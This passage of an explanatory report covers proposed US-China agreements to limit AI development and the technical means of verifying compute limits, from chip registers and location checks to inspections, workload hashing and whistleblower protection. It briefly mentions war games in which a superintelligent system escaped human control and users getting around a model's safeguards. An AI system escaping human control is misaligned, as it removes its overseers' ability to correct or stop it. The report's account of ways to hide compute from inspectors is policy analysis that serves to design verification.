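A collapse could also help an autocracy win. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent, a much smaller gap than today's. Chinese companies also know all the published methods. If both sides destroyed each other's data centres, the chips they had kept in storage would leave the United States with about ten times as much compute as China. Otherwise, China would be in a far better position to win than it is now. Davidson thinks this could end in a single global dictator, but still believes the plan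 would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

Davidson's alternative is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. The drawback is that gains from more chips are probably safer than gains from new kinds of software whose reasoning people can't read. But governments could add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable chips they had already built. Davidson's approach is therefore the better starting point for anyone who doubts that the deal would last. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's authors, describes a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

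### Who would gain from a tie

Even if Washington and Beijing both feared losing control of AI, they would disagree about who should be ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract Beijing by giving China access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

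Under the square-root formula, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning would accept an equal split only if it thought the deal would remove a risk of at least 12 percent that racing would end in a catastrophe that left both sides with nothing. Many AI researchers put the risk around that level, but few American officials talk as if they do.

Kokotajlo calls the deal "somewhat unlikely" and guesses that the United States would be harder to persuade than China. Americans may worry more about losing control of AI, but their lead tempts them to carry on. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously now and believe that time is on their side. More accidents could change their minds, as could realising that their chip shortage will keep them behind. Export controls might therefore help a deal by persuading China that it can't win, but Kokotajlo thinks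 that so far they have probably made cooperation less likely.

Plan A also leaves much of the bargaining undone. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan covers monitoring and mutual destruction in great detail but has no real procedures for making decisions. For example, the two governments would have to settle when to raise the ceiling and what to do if only one of them thought raising it was safe. The draft treaty at least provides a council and vetoes, so negotiators could sensibly combine its institutions with Plan A's gradual progress.

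The United States may not need a deal with China before it regulates its own AI companies. The researcher Richard Ngo objects that Plan A assumes each country will regulate AI only if the other does, although many Americans already want strict rules for domestic reasons. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and now thinks it might have been better to show the United States regulating its own companies first and approaching China if China raced ahead. This would avoid part of the bargaining problem, but an American government that greatly feared a Chinese victory would limit its companies only as far as its lead allowed.

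### What governments have agreed

Before President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the three-day summit, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that there were no major breakthroughs.

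The U.S. and Chinese governments used different names for their talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the name doesn't mean that the two countries have begun talks on limiting superintelligence. To negotiate a real limit, they would have to agree on exactly what it covered.

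The summit's results would fit into the first stage of the draft treaty, which begins with confidence-building measures, but they are still far from what either plan requires. Neither country has promised to declare its chips, admit inspectors or hold back any model. The channel could prevent a war over an accident, but it gives neither side a reason to think the other is less likely to win the AI race.

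Both detailed plans start with the United States and China because an agreement without them would not affect the main race. A halt would also have to cover many other countries, which might resent rules written by two superpowers, so wider talks could help bring them in. Strict limits would probably take years to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

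By early December, the United States and China had not announced any joint limit on AI development. Lifland called on 1 December for an international deal, which could be either Plan A or a halt like the one in the draft treaty. An American pause before the deal would be partly meant to show China that the United States was serious.

Governments can change course quickly when they are frightened. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to ordering a halt to Claude's deployment because officials feared users could get around its safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, although an alliance had seemed out of the question before. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have run about 100 war games on AI. In a fair number of them, the players representing the United States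 and China agreed to shut AI down together, but usually only after a superintelligent system had escaped human control.

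## Verifying an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each could probably learn to check the other's large data centres within a few years. Hidden sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips would be much harder to find. Such sites could do more as training methods become more efficient, so an agreement that limits only chips becomes harder to verify every year.

### Why most proposals count chips

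Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms can fit on a disk, so an inspector could never be sure of having found every copy. Chips are easier to track. Training a leading model takes thousands of them for months, and they use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes.

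Few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty for a halt, note that Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. China's own chip industry is a partial exception, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early scheme for verifying training runs by monitoring chips, and later proposals have built on it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that:

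1. the work a data centre declared really happened as described;
2. that work followed the rules;
3. the data centre did no other large-scale work;
4. the country has no undeclared data centres.

A country that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to catch it. If inspectors caught 99 percent of violations at declared data centres but found only 30 percent of secret ones, the country would build a secret data centre and have a 70 percent chance of avoiding detection.

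### Counting chips and tracing them from the factory

The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location and the chips' serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own a cluster that had to be registered. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until they were destroyed under supervision.

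A register gives inspectors a list to check, though it can't reveal a chip that its owner left out. If they find an unlisted chip, the country has either lost track of it or lied.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by allowing American and Soviet inspectors to watch the gates of certain missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them. Chips are much easier to hide than missiles, so inspectors would have to work inside the factory and keep records from the first stage of production.

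A chip can help to show roughly where it is after it has been sold. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its signal must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is not in Beijing, but it could not show which building the chip is in or what it is doing.

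CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study, found that such checks would be affordable and would produce useful leads, which inspectors could investigate in person. It also warned that they have significant shortcomings. A chip will not reply if its owner has disconnected it, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners of existing chips could refuse the necessary software update.

The American chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still considering in November, would require it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill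 Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could do it.

US authorities already hide tracking devices in some AI chip shipments that they think smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips reach China, some through universities and some through South-East Asia.

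### Finding and inspecting data centres

Satellites can detect the buildings, electrical substations and waste heat of a large data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden site could be mistaken for another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so they suggest visiting every smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

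Inspectors at a declared site compare serial numbers with the register and look for signs of tampering. The draft treaty also allows up to 20 challenge inspections of undeclared sites a year in any one country. The country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

The treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Other countries could treat a veto as a sign of guilt, but they still wouldn't know what was in the building.

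Inspectors can examine a random sample of the chips at declared sites instead of every chip. If a fraction q of a country's chips took part in a forbidden training run and kept a record of it, examining s chips at random will find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)^s. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips took part, inspectors need to examine about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. If only 100 took part, they need to examine about 3,000.

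Using a fuller version of this formula, Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million fast chips, about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would have a 90 percent chance of catching any training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the draft treaty bans runs a tenth of that size, and catching those by the same method would take about 2,300 inspectors. This is one reason to gather chips into a few permanently monitored sites, as the treaty would require.

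### Checking what the chips computed

The comparison with nuclear inspection is least helpful when inspectors need to know what equipment is being used for. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or, if run for longer in a different arrangement, material for bombs. IAEA inspectors can tell which by measuring how enriched the uranium is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a data centre, by contrast, contains no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation.

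Shavit's scheme creates such a trace deliberately.

1. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the model in its memory. The chip stores a hash of the copy, a short code that is practically impossible to get from any other data.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model.
3. An inspector reads the hash from the chip, and the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for it.
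4. The two sides check on a secure computer that training according to the transcript would have produced that model. They can then check the size of the run and whether it used forbidden data.

The copies have to be made at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could load a permitted model just before each one. The checks also have to work without repeating the whole run, since a repeat would take as much computation as the original and would not give exactly the same result.

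The scheme has several gaps. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish that work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Once somebody has trained a forbidden model, they can copy it and run it elsewhere without leaving a record on the original chips.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about monitoring devices outside the chip than about new security features inside it. Those features would take years to design and deploy. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust Nvidia's design and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. A monitoring device on a network cable can use older, simpler parts that both countries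 could inspect or make together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to develop and install, though they say the cost and difficulty at scale are unknown.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and a time for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the record. Determining whether that work was allowed would require a separate check.

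Another approach is to measure a chip's electricity use, which follows different patterns when it is training a model and when it is answering users' questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from an Nvidia H200, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also covers using physical signals to identify what a chip is doing. Measurements on one chip are far from a working inspection system. In a data centre, a government could make thousands of chips waste electricity to disguise a forbidden training run.

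A cruder method is to limit what the chips can do. Chips must exchange much more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables would largely prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Slow cables would be a weaker barrier if developers learned to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. Harack and colleagues include this among several deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

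### Protecting people who report violations

People who work on a secret project can reveal things that satellites can't detect. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against anyone who reported a violation in good faith, cancel any contract that required silence, and offer asylum to the person and their family. Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical to building the best models.

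Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87 percent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 percent. It is also 18 percent if 200 people know but each has only a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it, which may be more realistic in a country where informers risk prison and their relatives can't leave.

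China would probably hear about a secret American project sooner than the United States would hear about a Chinese one. As AI agents do more of the research, fewer people in either country will know enough to report a secret project.

| Step | How ready it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Possible now | Where data centres are and how much compute each has |
| Tracing chips | Sales records exist, but location checks need more testing | Who buys chips, and how many |
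| Finding data centres | Ready for the largest sites | The methods of intelligence agencies that share evidence |
| Inspecting data centres | Possible now | Equipment, and weak points that a saboteur could use |
| Checking computation | A few years of serious work (Harack and colleagues) | Models, training methods and users' data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Less than a year | Anything the person knows |

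### Reassuring a rival without giving it the technology

The most valuable check also exposes the most. If Chinese inspectors could read the code and data behind the best American model, they could give China much of what it needed to catch up. The leader has more to lose from this than the follower, so a government that fears an autocratic victory will want strict inspections in the other country and lenient ones in its own. Even a list of data centres would help a rival plan sabotage, although the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

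Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard together. The developer would send encrypted data to it, and the inspector would send secret tests. The computers would run the tests and release only the results. If each result is either "pass" or "fail", 1,000 tests can reveal at most 1,000 bits of information. A model with a trillion parameters of eight bits each contains eight trillion bits, so nobody could steal it from the test results.

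The operators of the neutral data centre also have to know that the developer has sent the real model. They could compare its hash with those recorded when the model was trained or used, because a substitute would have a different hash.

Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic for confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect capable attackers could break the current versions. In principle, purely mathematical proofs could also show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but in 2023 Shavit found them far too slow for leading training runs.

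Monitoring devices also need protection from the owners of the buildings that house them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place, so the nuclear comparison is useful here.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design that puts each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that checks its work. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concentrated work.

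Such a device could also become a weapon, since whoever controlled it could switch off a country's AI. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of it for enforcement. A government might still refuse to put it in computers its army depended on.

Military computing is the hardest part to verify. The draft treaty would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, so a government that wanted to cheat would do it at a military base. Harack and colleagues suggest housing military chips in movable containers, which inspectors could examine before the army took them to a secret location. They think detailed rules for AI in drones and other weapons would remain difficult to verify even after five years of serious effort. An agreement could therefore limit the training of new models long before it could limit the armed drones that an autocrat might use against protesters.

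### Why the threshold has to keep falling

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its peak speed in a common number format. The largest unmonitored cluster, with 16 chips, would perform 6.4 × 10^15 per second. To reach the banned level, it would need

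10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. It would reach 10^22 in 18 days. Scher and colleagues give two years and 7.3 days, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic. The table uses the slower rate and adds their view of how easily inspectors could find each size of cluster.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | How hard it is to find |
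|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months | Hard |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

The 16-chip limit makes sense with today's methods, because few people would run a secret project for five years to produce a model weaker than many that already exist. A cluster of 1,000 chips is more worrying because it could pass the banned level in a month, and nobody knows whether inspectors would find it.

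Better algorithms make small clusters more dangerous. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that now takes 10^24 operations will take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, and 16 chips could train it in 22 days. To keep the same protection, the ban would have to start at almost the level where the treaty now requires only approval. If the countries instead lowered the limit on unmonitored clusters, they would have to cut it from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years.

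A cheat could finish even sooner by waiting for better methods. Someone who started today with 16 chips would need five years, but someone who started 18 months from now could finish in less than a year. The draft treaty's ban on research would prevent this if it worked, but the ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it.

### Undeclared sites and chips already sold

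Inspectors can follow new chips from the factory, but they would have to search for existing ones. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. A secret project that gathered just 10,000 of them could perform 10^24 operations in three days.

Under a halt, the forbidden level of compute stays the same or falls, so an old chip is dangerous for as long as it works. Scher and colleagues are therefore right to insist on finding the existing stock of chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber it. Shavit expected old chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them, which is true if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, because those need ever more compute.

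Power records could help find hidden sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how a country might hide clusters of chips inside American industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity. It counts a site as a possible host if its average power demand is more than five times that of the hidden chips. By that rule, a country could hide a 30-megawatt cluster, or about 23,000 H100s, in any plant that used more than 150 megawatts. It could hide smaller clusters in many more places, but would need more of them to do the same work.

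Random inspections are more likely to detect a large network of hidden sites than a single one. If ten of 500 possible hosts contain hidden chips, inspectors need to visit about 130 at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one host does, they need to visit 475. The draft treaty's 20 challenge inspections a year would be far too few for random searches, so inspectors would need tips from spies, power companies or whistleblowers.

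Imperfect verification can still be useful. Suppose a government is 70 percent sure that its rival is complying but needs to be 85 percent sure, as in the earlier example where it greatly feared defeat. If inspectors who would detect 59 percent of secret projects find nothing, the government's confidence rises to 85 percent. For its confidence to reach 95 percent, the inspectors would need to detect about 88 percent.

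The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much a government expects to gain. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* uses the standard rule that a rational government cheats only if the chance of escaping detection times the gain exceeds the chance of getting caught times the penalty. If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance must be 95 percent. A government that expected secret superintelligence to let it dominate the world might think the gain even larger, and no inspection system would be certain to deter it.

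### How much warning detection must give

Finding a violation helps only if other countries can still stop it. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after finding signs that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused, and despite 13 years of warning, other governments failed to stop it from testing its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

AI could leave much less time to respond to cheating. Under the draft treaty, an accused country has five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Council approves a visit. Governments would then need time to study the evidence and act. If this took ten weeks, a hidden cluster of more than about 400 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations before anyone stopped it, even if inspectors noticed the run on its first day.

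Such a run would break the treaty but would probably not be a catastrophe, since companies have already trained larger models. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. If it took 10^26 operations, a hidden cluster would need more than about 41,000 H100s to finish within the ten weeks, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding a site that large before it was finished. If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, about 500 chips would be enough four years later.

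Inspectors should look for people gathering chips and building power supplies, because waiting for evidence of a training run could leave too little time to respond. They could also gain time by investigating runs at a fraction of the forbidden size and inspecting chips continuously, as Shavit suggests.

The surest way to get more warning would be to have fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries shut down existing chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. The researchers decided against this because people would lose the benefits of today's AI, and because they think monitoring can work. A government that doubts anyone can enforce the ban on research has good reason to prefer the shutdown.
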